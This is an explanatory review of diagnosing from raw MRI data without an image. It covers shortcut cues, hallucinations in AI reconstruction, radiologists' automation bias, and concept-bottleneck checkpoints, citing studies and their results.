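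More recently, in *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the lungs in chest X-rays with a box and trained networks on what was left. Even without the part of the picture that should matter, the networks detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else.

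Researchers can't black out the lungs directly in k-space, because every value there depends on the whole image. With complete raw data, they could compute the image, cover the lungs and transform the result back, but with only a small fraction of k-space they couldn't cleanly separate the lungs from their surroundings.

### Cues that nobody can see

People can't see every false cue in an image. Bender and colleagues corrected the streaks and other visible faults in the images from two of their devices, but a network could still tell the devices apart perfectly (AUROC 1.0). They also trained networks to detect narrowed arteries on data in which one device had scanned more of the patients and the other more of the healthy people. The AUROC fell sharply when they changed the link between device and disease in the test data, which showed that the networks had used the device as a clue. *Localising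 Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same group in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease relied on signs of sex and race that people could not see in the scans.

In such cases, statistical tests are more useful than looking at pictures, and they work just as well for direct inference. *SHORTKIT-ML* collects methods that search for shortcuts in a network's latent representation. However, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that being able to identify the hospital or scanner from a latent representation doesn't show that the diagnosis relies on that information. A better test is to remove the information and check whether the diagnosis changes. The review describes an experiment on microscope images in which this lowered the AUROC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the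 AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

González-Cebrián and colleagues found a false cue without an image of the patient. Their gradient-free protocol raised false alarms on 16 percent of healthy slices. These tended to have a strong overall signal, which means more tissue, so the researchers concluded that the network was misclassifying large healthy slices as having a small lesion. Two other methods also overestimated healthy slices, so the fault probably lay in the signal rather than the network. But the researchers knew which slices were healthy only because they had simulated the slices.

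The statistical tests all require somebody to suspect a cue first and have a record of it. A researcher can test for the effect of the hospital if the data list the hospital. Probably no dataset records arrows drawn on an X-ray, and DeGrave and colleagues found those by looking. Newer, automated methods also depend on pictures. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents examine a classifier for collapsed lungs whose training cases all had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. For each feature inside the network, an agent receives a row of X-rays with the relevant patches highlighted and rates from 0 to 10 whether they mark the disease or something else, such as the drain.

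Raw k-space data would at least lack some cues, such as the arrows and text that people add to a finished image. But it would still contain differences between scanners, which may be easier for a network to detect before reconstruction has smoothed them.

### A cheap test or no scan at all

Advocates of direct inference would answer that it should be compared with having no scan at all, since many people who might benefit from an MRI scan never get one. In *The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic*, Du and colleagues propose their method for first-round screening in regions with few medical resources. González-Cebrián and colleagues point out that screening is usually meant to answer a closed question, such as whether there is too much fluid in the brain. They think a handheld device costing less than 3,000 euros, with a one-sided magnet and a single radio coil, could answer that question. A person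 who would otherwise have no scan loses nothing by not having an image, and a rectal tumour would go unseen either way.

This argument is strong if the cheap test reaches people who wouldn't otherwise be scanned. It doesn't apply to a hospital that uses the test to replace scans its patients already receive.

Medicine also relies on many tests that give no picture. The Swedish programmes begin with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate, and generally send only men with at least 3 nanograms per millilitre for an MRI scan. Nobody can tell by looking at a PSA value whether it is right, but a laboratory can check its equipment with a sample containing a known amount of the protein, and it can retest stored blood by another method. There is no comparable standard for checking a classifier's probability of disease.

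Galleri, a blood test for many cancers at once, is a closer parallel because trained software interprets patterns in DNA fragments. Researchers evaluated it in a randomised trial of about 142,000 people in England. One group received three annual tests in addition to the usual screening.

The NHS-Galleri trial aimed to reduce the number of cancers that doctors found at stage III or IV. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the rate in the Galleri group was 1.03 times the rate in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), so the trial missed its main goal. However, stage IV diagnoses fell by 22 percent in the second round and 26 percent in the third, according to CLP Magazine's *Galleri Multi Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses NHS Trial*.

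The trial supports the advocates on one point, which is that outcome statistics can test a method nobody can inspect, and the results can be unwelcome. No such trial has yet tested direct inference.

### What a trial can tell one patient

Suppose a trial shows that an imageless test detects 90 percent of people with a disease and correctly clears 90 percent of those without it. If 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them are ill, it flags 90 sick people and 990 healthy ones. About one in 12 flagged people is ill, and ordinary scans can then show which ones. Anastasio (2026) accepts in *Beyond Algorithms* that measures such as AUROC can be a reasonable guide for this kind of screening, where software selects cases for a person to review.

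The test also clears 8,920 people, of whom 10 are ill. Based on the trial, a doctor can with good reason tell each of them that their risk of being ill is about 1 in 890. But she can't tell which 10 are ill, and she has no image to check for a reason to doubt the result.

Averages can also hide a group for whom the test fails. If a trial includes 30 people with a metal hip and the test makes no mistakes on them, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as about 10 percent. A radiologist would see the distortion around the hip in the first such patient. A trial can also miss a false cue that works in the participating hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even testing on outside data may miss a cue that is also present there. The test might then fail when a hospital buys a different scanner.

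A trial also measures only the errors its designers chose to count. Anastasio points out more generally that how researchers define a problem determines which failures they can detect. If a trial of a prostate cancer detector counted only prostate cancers, the man with the rectal tumour would be recorded as a correct negative as long as his prostate was healthy.

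## How good a check is the image when there is one?

A radiologist who doubts a reported tear can look for it in the image, but this check works only if the image shows the knee correctly and she trusts her own reading. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) includes a reconstruction that removed the signs of a meniscal tear in the original data. A radiologist who relied on that image would overrule a program that had correctly reported the tear.

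### How a reconstruction loses or invents a lesion

A reconstruction network fills the gaps in a fast scan using a learned prior, which is what it learned from earlier scans about how bodies usually look. Suppose the two-pixel scanner records only the sum, 10. In 90 percent of the training pictures with that sum, both pixels had a brightness of 5. In the other 10 percent, a lesion made the left pixel 9 and the right pixel 1.

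The network's output depends on how it was trained. If training minimises the average squared error, the best output is the average of those pictures, 5.4 and 4.6, in which the lesion has almost vanished. If training rewards realistic pictures, the network may always return 5 and 5, which looks healthy. Some newer networks sample at random from the pictures that fit, so they would return 9 and 1 about one time in ten, even for a healthy patient. All these outputs agree with the measured sum.

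As Çukur and colleagues note, the risk of losing real tissue features or showing false ones grows as the scanner collects less data. Older algorithms also fail when data are missing, but they usually leave streaks or blur that a radiologist recognises as a fault. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that look plausible (*Hallucinations in medical devices*, 2025). In their example, a network that sharpened a coarse CT image added two loops of bowel that the patient did not have. The loops look like ordinary anatomy, and the error is obvious only when the image is compared with one made from complete data. Granstedt and colleagues warn that an AI method could make fewer serious errors than an older one and still harm more patients, because doctors would catch fewer of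 them.

Another FDA group, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, using a brain scan with an artificial lesion added. They compared a conventional reconstruction with an AI reconstruction of the same data. Both show the lesion at 4-fold acceleration and lose it at 8-fold. The conventional 8-fold image is so poor that a radiologist would probably distrust it, but the AI 8-fold image looks good enough for a diagnosis. The AI image also has a smaller average pixel error than the conventional 4-fold image, which still shows the lesion.

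Delfino and colleagues also describe a CT study by Jensen and colleagues, in which three radiologists looked for liver metastases. The radiologists gave the AI images a slightly higher average quality score than the conventional ones, 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.4, but found only 136 of the 161 metastases in them, compared with 159 in the conventional images. The AI images came from scans with a lower radiation dose, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the dose. In either case, the radiologists' higher quality scores did not correspond to better detection.

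False findings occur in practice too. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose hip images, reconstructed by neural networks, showed cartilage damage that he did not have. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product for faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, but 84.8 percent of the accelerated scans contained new artefacts. In two patients, new bright or dark areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other images of the same areas, from the same examinations, exposed the errors by showing no lesions.

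AI reconstruction can also make lesions easier to find. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI methods on scans of 47 patients, and the newer one did better. The study doesn't show how either method compares with a conventional reconstruction.

### Do these errors mislead diagnostic software?

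In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software reads the reconstructed image. They used 501 brain MRI examinations of patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They simulated faster or lower-dose scans, reconstructed the images with three kinds of network, and gave the reconstructions to diagnostic networks trained on the original images.

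The diagnostic networks lost little accuracy as the images got worse. As the simulated MRI scans became faster, the PSNR of the brain images fell by more than 10 decibels, but the Dice score for outlining the tumours varied by no more than about 3 percent. For the X-rays, the average AUROC over 12 findings varied by 1 percent. Accuracy fell slightly more for subtle findings. With one of the reconstruction networks, the AUROC for lung lesions fell from 0.79 to 0.77 as the noise increased, while the AUROC for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, stayed at 0.91.

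This is reassuring about tumours large enough to survive the reconstruction, but it doesn't make the lost lesion that Delfino and colleagues reported any less worrying. Because every patient in the brain collection had a tumour, training on those patients may have made the reconstruction networks less likely to erase one, and the experiment could not show whether the networks would add a false tumour to an image of a healthy brain.

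Wohlrapp and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction makes diagnostic software less fair. For each finding, they compared groups of patients on the share of sick people the software detected and the share of healthy people it wrongly flagged, and took the largest gap. Across 36 combinations of X-ray finding and reconstruction network, the gap between men and women grew significantly in eight and shrank significantly in none. The gap between older and younger patients grew in four and shrank in eight. Some changes were about 5 percentage points.

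Most of the unfairness was there before reconstruction. On the original images, the average gap was already 17 points for age, 7 for race and 5 for sex. Retraining the reconstruction networks to narrow the gaps helped somewhat with the X-rays but gave inconsistent results with the brain scans. Wohlrapp and colleagues recommend correcting the diagnostic networks first. A radiologist who views one image at a time cannot notice such a gap, because it appears only when someone compares error rates across many patients.

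### Comparing the image with the measurements

VarNet-Seg, the prostate system described earlier, uses the scanner's measurements to correct its image while producing it. Engineers can make the same comparison afterwards to test a finished image. Software takes the image z, calculates the data Az that the scanner would have recorded from it, and compares them with the actual data d. If

‖Az − d‖ < ε,

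where ε is the noise level, the image passes. This is the data-consistency test. It needs no expert and no better image for comparison, but the hospital must have kept the raw data.

If the two-pixel scanner recorded the sum as 10, the image "8 and 4" fails, but "5 and 5" and "9 and 1" both pass.

Iagaru and colleagues prove a limit on the false details that can get through. Let m be the true picture and h a false detail, so that the image shows m + h. The data calculated from the true picture differ from the actual data by less than ε, because only noise separates them. If the image passes the test, its calculated data also differ from the actual data by less than ε. The two sets of calculated data can therefore be at most 2ε apart. In MRI, they differ by exactly Ah, so

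‖Ah‖ ≤ 2ε.

A false detail can pass only if it would barely change the measurements. If the noise in the two-pixel scanner is always below 0.5, an image with one pixel too bright by 4 will fail. An image with the left pixel too bright by 4 and the right pixel too dark by 4 will pass, because the errors cancel in the sum.

The test therefore helps detect a network that ignores its data, but it gives no information about the part of k-space the scanner never measured.

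Iagaru and colleagues tested whether anything medically important could be hidden there by pasting details from some brain scans into others. They removed the part of each detail that an 8-fold accelerated scan would have measured, then blended the rest into the new image. A cyst of the pineal gland, a small gland deep in the brain, still looked like a cyst after this step, but adding it hardly changed the measurements. When a standard network reconstructed an image from those measurements, the cyst was missing. An image without the cyst would pass the data-consistency test even if the patient had one.

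The test does protect against some false lesions. Removing the measured part of a mass from another scan distorted it badly, so a reconstruction that falsely included that mass would fail the test.

A radiologist could use the same method to check whether the data rule out a particular lesion in a particular place. But she would have to choose both, so the method would not help with findings she hadn't thought of. Iagaru and colleagues also tried to automate the method by searching more than 16,500 brain slices for different brains with nearly the same measurements, but they found no pair close enough. Their experiment simulated a scanner with a single coil, and the several coils of a real scanner would rule out more false details.

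A better network can't remove the remaining uncertainty. If the pictures "5 and 5" and "9 and 1" both fit the data, a network that returns one of them will be completely wrong about some patients. Returning the midpoint, "7 and 3", would be partly wrong about every patient. Iagaru and colleagues show that no method's worst error can be smaller than half the distance between the two most different pictures that fit the data. Lowering that limit requires changing the scan, for example by collecting more data.

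### Radiologists who see the image and a wrong result

Even a correct image is a poor check if the person looking at it defers to the program. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice "automation bias". The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but the least experienced rated only 19.8 percent correctly when it was wrong.

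The system was fictional and was wrong more often than a hospital would probably accept. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used real software and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in MRI scans of 20 patients. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's markings and once without. In ten scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in an artery.

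The table shows how often the mammogram ratings were correct and how often the readers in the second experiment said an aneurysm was "certainly not present" where the software had wrongly marked one.

| Readers | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Arteries, no AI | Arteries, false AI marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
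| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, readers had the image that contradicted the program on the screen. Experience protected them completely against the false aneurysm markings, but only partly against the wrong mammogram ratings. This may be because a BI-RADS rating is a matter of degree, while a reader can follow an artery and see that it is only a loop. With only three readers at each level of experience in the aneurysm experiment, the difference may also be due to the individual readers.

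The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 percent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But when its markings were false, their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21 out of 30. Kim and colleagues may have strengthened this effect by first showing the readers five correct examples, which encouraged trust, and by telling them to look at the markings before the original images.

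Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marking even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. The image would then have worked as a check, by showing the radiologist that the program was probably wrong, but the patient would still get the extra examination.

People also defer to wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label.

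### Does an explanation help?

A program can show what its result is based on, for example with a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it, which in principle should make errors easier to catch. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested this with 94 radiographers and radiography students. The participants first judged X-rays of arms and hands by themselves, then saw a heat map, and finally the program's diagnosis. The researchers chose a program that did badly on these images, getting only 12 of 21 examinations right. Its feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the program was wrong, which is when they most needed the heat map to reveal the error.

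Two other experiments compared results with and without an explanation. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those who received explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy cases) of 83.8 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for those who received only the AI's results. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the diseased cases, so the explanations must have helped by preventing false alarms. In the other experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of the influential regions. The additional gain from the map was not statistically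 significant.

Written explanations have a similar problem. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. The group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation scored 5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

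However, the reasoning didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice. Those who saw it adopted the model's diagnosis in 30.4 percent of the cases where it was wrong. With the plain diagnosis, radiologists did so in 25.0 percent of such cases when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6 percent when it was not. Part of the reasoning group's advantage may come from better advice, because the model was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it didn't. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the model listed five diagnoses, adopting the first one in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

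In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, some physicians saw X-rays with annotations that marked the disease, and others saw the X-rays without annotations. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether annotations help people notice when the advice is wrong.

None of these experiments had a group that received the program's result without the image. They show that people often accept a wrong result even when they can see the image, but not how many more they would accept without it. In the aneurysm experiment, the very experienced readers rejected the false markings because they could see the arteries. With only the program's output, they would have had little basis for rejecting them.

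### When people do overrule the program

Some readers resist bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7 percent of cases. The pathologists were more inclined to keep their first assessment when the AI contradicted it, even if the AI was right. Having to commit to an answer first may protect people from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice. Answering first is not enough protection by itself, since the radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' experiment also did so.

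In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked mammograms after either an AI or a person had read them. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. But the AI made more false alarms, so the final decisions were less accurate with an AI first reader (80.8 percent correct) than with a human one (85.0 percent).

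Doctors sometimes change their assessment of an image without looking at it again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital's records would show that a doctor had reviewed the image and agreed with the program, but not whether the doctor had noticed something new in the image or had just trusted the program.

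Radiologists also overlook things when no AI is involved. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists didn't report it. A radiologist looking only for prostate cancer could miss a rectal tumour in the same way, though someone else could still find it in the stored image.

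### The image doesn't show what the program used

A radiologist can compare a program's answer with the image, but she can't see which features of the image led to that answer. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from medical images, although experts could not from the same images. If such a network reports pneumonia and a radiologist confirms it, she has checked the diagnosis for this patient but not whether the network also used the patient's race. Using race could make the network miss pneumonia more often in other patients.

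In 2024, William Lotter reported that part of networks' ability to recognise race in chest X-rays comes from the technical settings used to take the images. Correcting for those settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a program misses disease more often in some groups than in others.

A network that can recognise race, like one that can recognise the hospital, doesn't necessarily use that information in its diagnoses. Comparing error rates between racial groups is a more direct way to find out whether some patients are worse off, but it requires a record of each patient's race and enough patients in every group. Wohlrapp and colleagues had no record of race for the brain scans, and some groups in the X-ray data were so small that even sizeable differences could have been due to chance.

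## Which checkpoints can an imaging pipeline keep, and what do they cost?

Some pipelines base the diagnosis on another readable step, such as a map of tissues or a list of findings, so that people can see more of what led to it. Others skip the image for most patients and produce one only on request, when the program is unsure, or for a random sample.

### A tissue map between scan and diagnosis

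Eye clinics examine the retina with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan that measures how tissue reflects near-infrared light. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads these scans with two networks. The first turns the scan into a map that gives every point one of 15 labels, which cover healthy layers, signs of disease such as pockets of fluid, and faults in the image. The second receives only this map and outputs one of four recommendations for how urgently a specialist should see the patient, ranging from observation to urgent referral.

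The researchers trained the map network on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues in about three of each scan's 128 slices. They then ran it on 14,884 scans and trained the referral network on the resulting maps and the correct referrals. Referral errors never fed back into the map network, so training the referral network did not change what the map labels meant.

In a test on 997 patients, the system gave the wrong referral in 5.5 percent of cases. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 percent. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network that went straight from scan to referral, and it had the same 5.5 percent error rate. Using the tissue map therefore didn't measurably reduce accuracy on this task, but it required people to outline tissues by hand in roughly 2,600 slices.

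That labour helped when the researchers switched to a scanner from another manufacturer. At first, 46.6 percent of referrals were wrong, because the tissue looked different and the map network mislabelled it as extra layers of retina. The researchers outlined tissues in 152 scans from the new device, retrained the map network on old and new scans together, and left the referral network unchanged. The system then made 4 errors in 116 patients, or 3.4 percent. A correct map looks much the same whichever scanner took the picture, so the referral network, which had been trained on almost 15,000 scans, still worked. On a third device, adding six outlined scans lowered the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 percent, though that collection contained only 61 scans.

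The failure on the second scanner was also easy to spot, because the system's five separately trained copies of the map network produced very different maps. Opening the maps, or using software to measure how much they differed, would have warned a doctor before they acted on a referral.

The map gives each point a single label, so signs of a disease that appears only as a subtle change of texture within a layer may never reach the referral network. De Fauw and colleagues say such a map may not be enough for some uses of radiomics. A doctor also needs the scan itself to check the outlines. If a network such as k-MTR outlines a heart without producing an image, a cardiologist can judge whether the outline has a plausible shape, but not whether it fits this patient's heart.

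### A list of named findings

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to a list of findings, called concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who count the retina system as an example, tested the method on X-rays of knees with arthritis. One network, g, estimates ten findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. Another network, f, calculates the severity from those ten numbers alone:

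severity = f(g(X-ray)).

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a fault in the image can change that number and run f again.

On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 with joint training and 0.44 for a standard network without the list. The list did not increase the error here, probably because radiologists grade the arthritis from the same findings, so it leaves out little that matters. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimates with radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

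In a second test, the models had to name a bird's species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The standard network misidentified 17.5 percent of the photographs, compared with 19.9 percent for joint training and about 24 percent when the researchers trained the attribute network without regard to species. Many medical tasks are probably more like the bird test than the knee test, because nobody has a complete list of the signs that distinguish one disease from another.

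A list can also make false cues less useful. Koh and colleagues placed each bird species against its own type of background during training, then swapped the backgrounds before testing. The standard network misnamed 63 percent of the birds, and the joint model misnamed 48 percent. The same wing colour occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to wing colour.

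Engineers could instead try to extract the findings from a standard network after it is trained. When Koh and colleagues did this with the knee X-rays, the typical error in the findings was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for models trained on the list of findings. A radiologist also couldn't change the predicted severity by correcting the extracted findings, because the prediction doesn't depend on them.

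### Finding the concepts inside a trained network

A list of concepts written in advance may omit some that a network needs. In March 2026, De Santis, Tong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Polytechnic University of Milan published *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, which describes a method that looks for concepts a trained network already uses. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the original network's internal numbers as a list in which only a few entries are active for any one image. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable feature.

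The researchers then show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference. GPT-4.1 also marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. With these labels, the researchers train a new layer to detect the concepts and a weighted sum to turn them into a diagnosis. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly 12 dollars for the 73 concepts used for skin lesions.

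To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts matter to a prediction. They multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95 percent of the total. If the contributions are 50, 30, 16, 2 and 2, the count is three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | Original network | Average count of 5 | Average over counts from 5 to 30 |
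|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 79.37 | 72.75 | 75.51 |
| Birds | 76.67 | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| Everyday objects | 76.15 | 72.18 | 73.64 |

With a concept count of five, the best earlier method in the comparison reached 64.55 percent on skin lesions, so the new method is a clear improvement. It still misclassifies 6.6 more lesions per 100 than the network it came from. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis acknowledges that uninterpretable models perform better. The article describes five concepts as the limit for each prediction, but in the paper five is an average, so some predictions depend on more.

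In one example, the model misdiagnosed a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. This is a selected example, and the paper does not report how often such corrections succeed. The concept labels came from GPT-4.1 rather than dermatologists, so a concept's name may not match what a dermatologist would mean by it.

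### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept's score can contain information unrelated to its name, and the next network can use it. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained one network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a collection with every 4 and 5 removed, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network used the two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69 percent of the time, though it should have done no better than guessing.

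This happens because a score is a matter of degree. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get 0.03 where the 0 gets 0.001. Both round to "no", but the next network receives the exact numbers and can learn what they usually go with. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so separate training, which protects an image from scrambling, doesn't prevent leakage. Rounding every score to yes or no helps only partly, because a long enough list of yes-or-no answers can still encode a lot about the picture.

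Because of leakage, an accurate diagnosis is weak evidence that the listed findings are right. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained concept models to recognise malignant masses in mammograms when few or no patients had concept labels. Averaged over settings with labels for 0 to 20 percent of patients, the standard concept model's AUROC was 0.819 for the diagnosis, close to that of a network without concepts, but 0.585 for the concepts, only slightly better than guessing.

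Ma and Gilhuijs improved the list by giving the model statistics, such as how often malignant masses have a certain kind of margin. They used these to set the starting weights between findings and diagnosis, and to adjust the average findings predicted for unlabelled patients. With labels for 10 percent of patients, the concept AUROC for masses rose from 0.619 to 0.741. However, they calculated the statistics from existing concept labels, so a hospital without such labels would save less work than this gain suggests.

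De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the names of their bird concepts with random words. When ten or more concepts could contribute, the random words gave about the same accuracy as the real concepts. The real ones did better only under tighter limits. A short list therefore leaves less room for leakage, as well as making an explanation easier to read. Even with the limit, the random words did much better than chance, so some leakage remains.

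Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty that pulls the score towards 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. If all patients with a bone spur get nearly the same score, it can't contain much other information about them. The drawback is that the diagnosis can no longer use leaked information to make up for concepts missing from the list.

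Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that leakage can be harmless when the list is incomplete, if the extra information stays separate from the part of a score that a person changes. This may preserve both accuracy and the ability to make corrections. But for someone checking the diagnosis, part of its basis is again a set of unnamed numbers.

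### When a correction makes the diagnosis worse

Correcting wrong findings often improves the diagnosis on average. When Ma and Gilhuijs replaced every wrong finding with the right one, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. The gain for nodules is probably inflated, because radiologists' ratings supplied both the findings and the label "malignant" in that collection, so the corrected findings partly revealed the label.

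A radiologist in a hurry will correct only some of a program's findings, and that can harm the patient. Suppose a program adds 2 points for a spiky margin and 2 for an irregular shape, and flags a breast mass at 2 points or more. A malignant mass has a smooth margin and an irregular shape, but the program records a spiky margin and a regular shape. The errors cancel out, so the total is still 2 and the program flags the mass. If the radiologist corrects only the margin, the total falls to 0 and the program no longer flags the mass.

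Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested the effect of partial corrections using bird photographs and 80 different lists of 50 attributes. They trained the models to do well once every attribute was correct, then corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2 percent of the orders, the average prediction was at some point worse than with no corrections, though this count includes even minute increases in error. At the worst point, the typical probability given to the right species fell by about half a percent, for example from 0.500 to 0.497. Predictions for individual photographs may have worsened much more than the average. The harm tended to be greater when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species.

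Adding a training penalty for harmful steps cut the share of such orders to 51.4 percent and hardly changed accuracy. But Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that a program that ignored all corrections would also do no harm. Using the same kind of bird models, they found that the penalty increased the prediction error for all 80 lists. Almost all of that increase was present before anyone made a correction, so corrections looked less harmful partly because the predictions started out worse.

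Lai and colleagues also studied breast ultrasound, using six features that experienced readers had labelled, including the margin and orientation of a mass. They compared training for the average set of corrections with training for the worst set. Worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the benefit by more. The researchers gave both models the same starting predictions to isolate the response to corrections, so the result doesn't show which model would work better in a hospital. Before any correction, the worst-case model had a slightly higher AUROC on all three image collections. A developer who looked only at accuracy and harm would choose the worst-case model, even though it benefits less from a radiologist's corrections.

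People can check named findings if they have something to compare them with. In the *RadPRISM* (2026) reader study, readers judged a program's chest X-ray labels one by one. They rated 97 to 99 percent of the labels for central venous lines as correct, but only 73 to 77 percent of those for feeding tubes. Without an X-ray, "feeding tube: no" would be as hard to check as the diagnosis. With only a concept list computed from raw data, a doctor could check whether the findings fit the diagnosis, but not whether either is true of the patient.

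### An image on demand

A direct-inference system can produce an image as an extra output. Zhang and colleagues attached a new decoder to k-MTR's k-space network and trained it to turn the latent representation into heart images. On simulated data at 4-fold acceleration, the images reached a PSNR of 38.18 decibels, compared with 38.30 for k-GIN, a dedicated reconstruction method. Their squared error was therefore about 3 percent higher.

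A cardiologist could use such an image to check for patient movement or an unexpected mass, within the limits of any learned reconstruction. But she couldn't use it to find out why k-MTR reported coronary artery disease, because k-MTR doesn't use the image to make the diagnosis. The k-space network is also adjusted separately for each medical task, so the version that reconstructs the image may differ from the version that makes the diagnosis.

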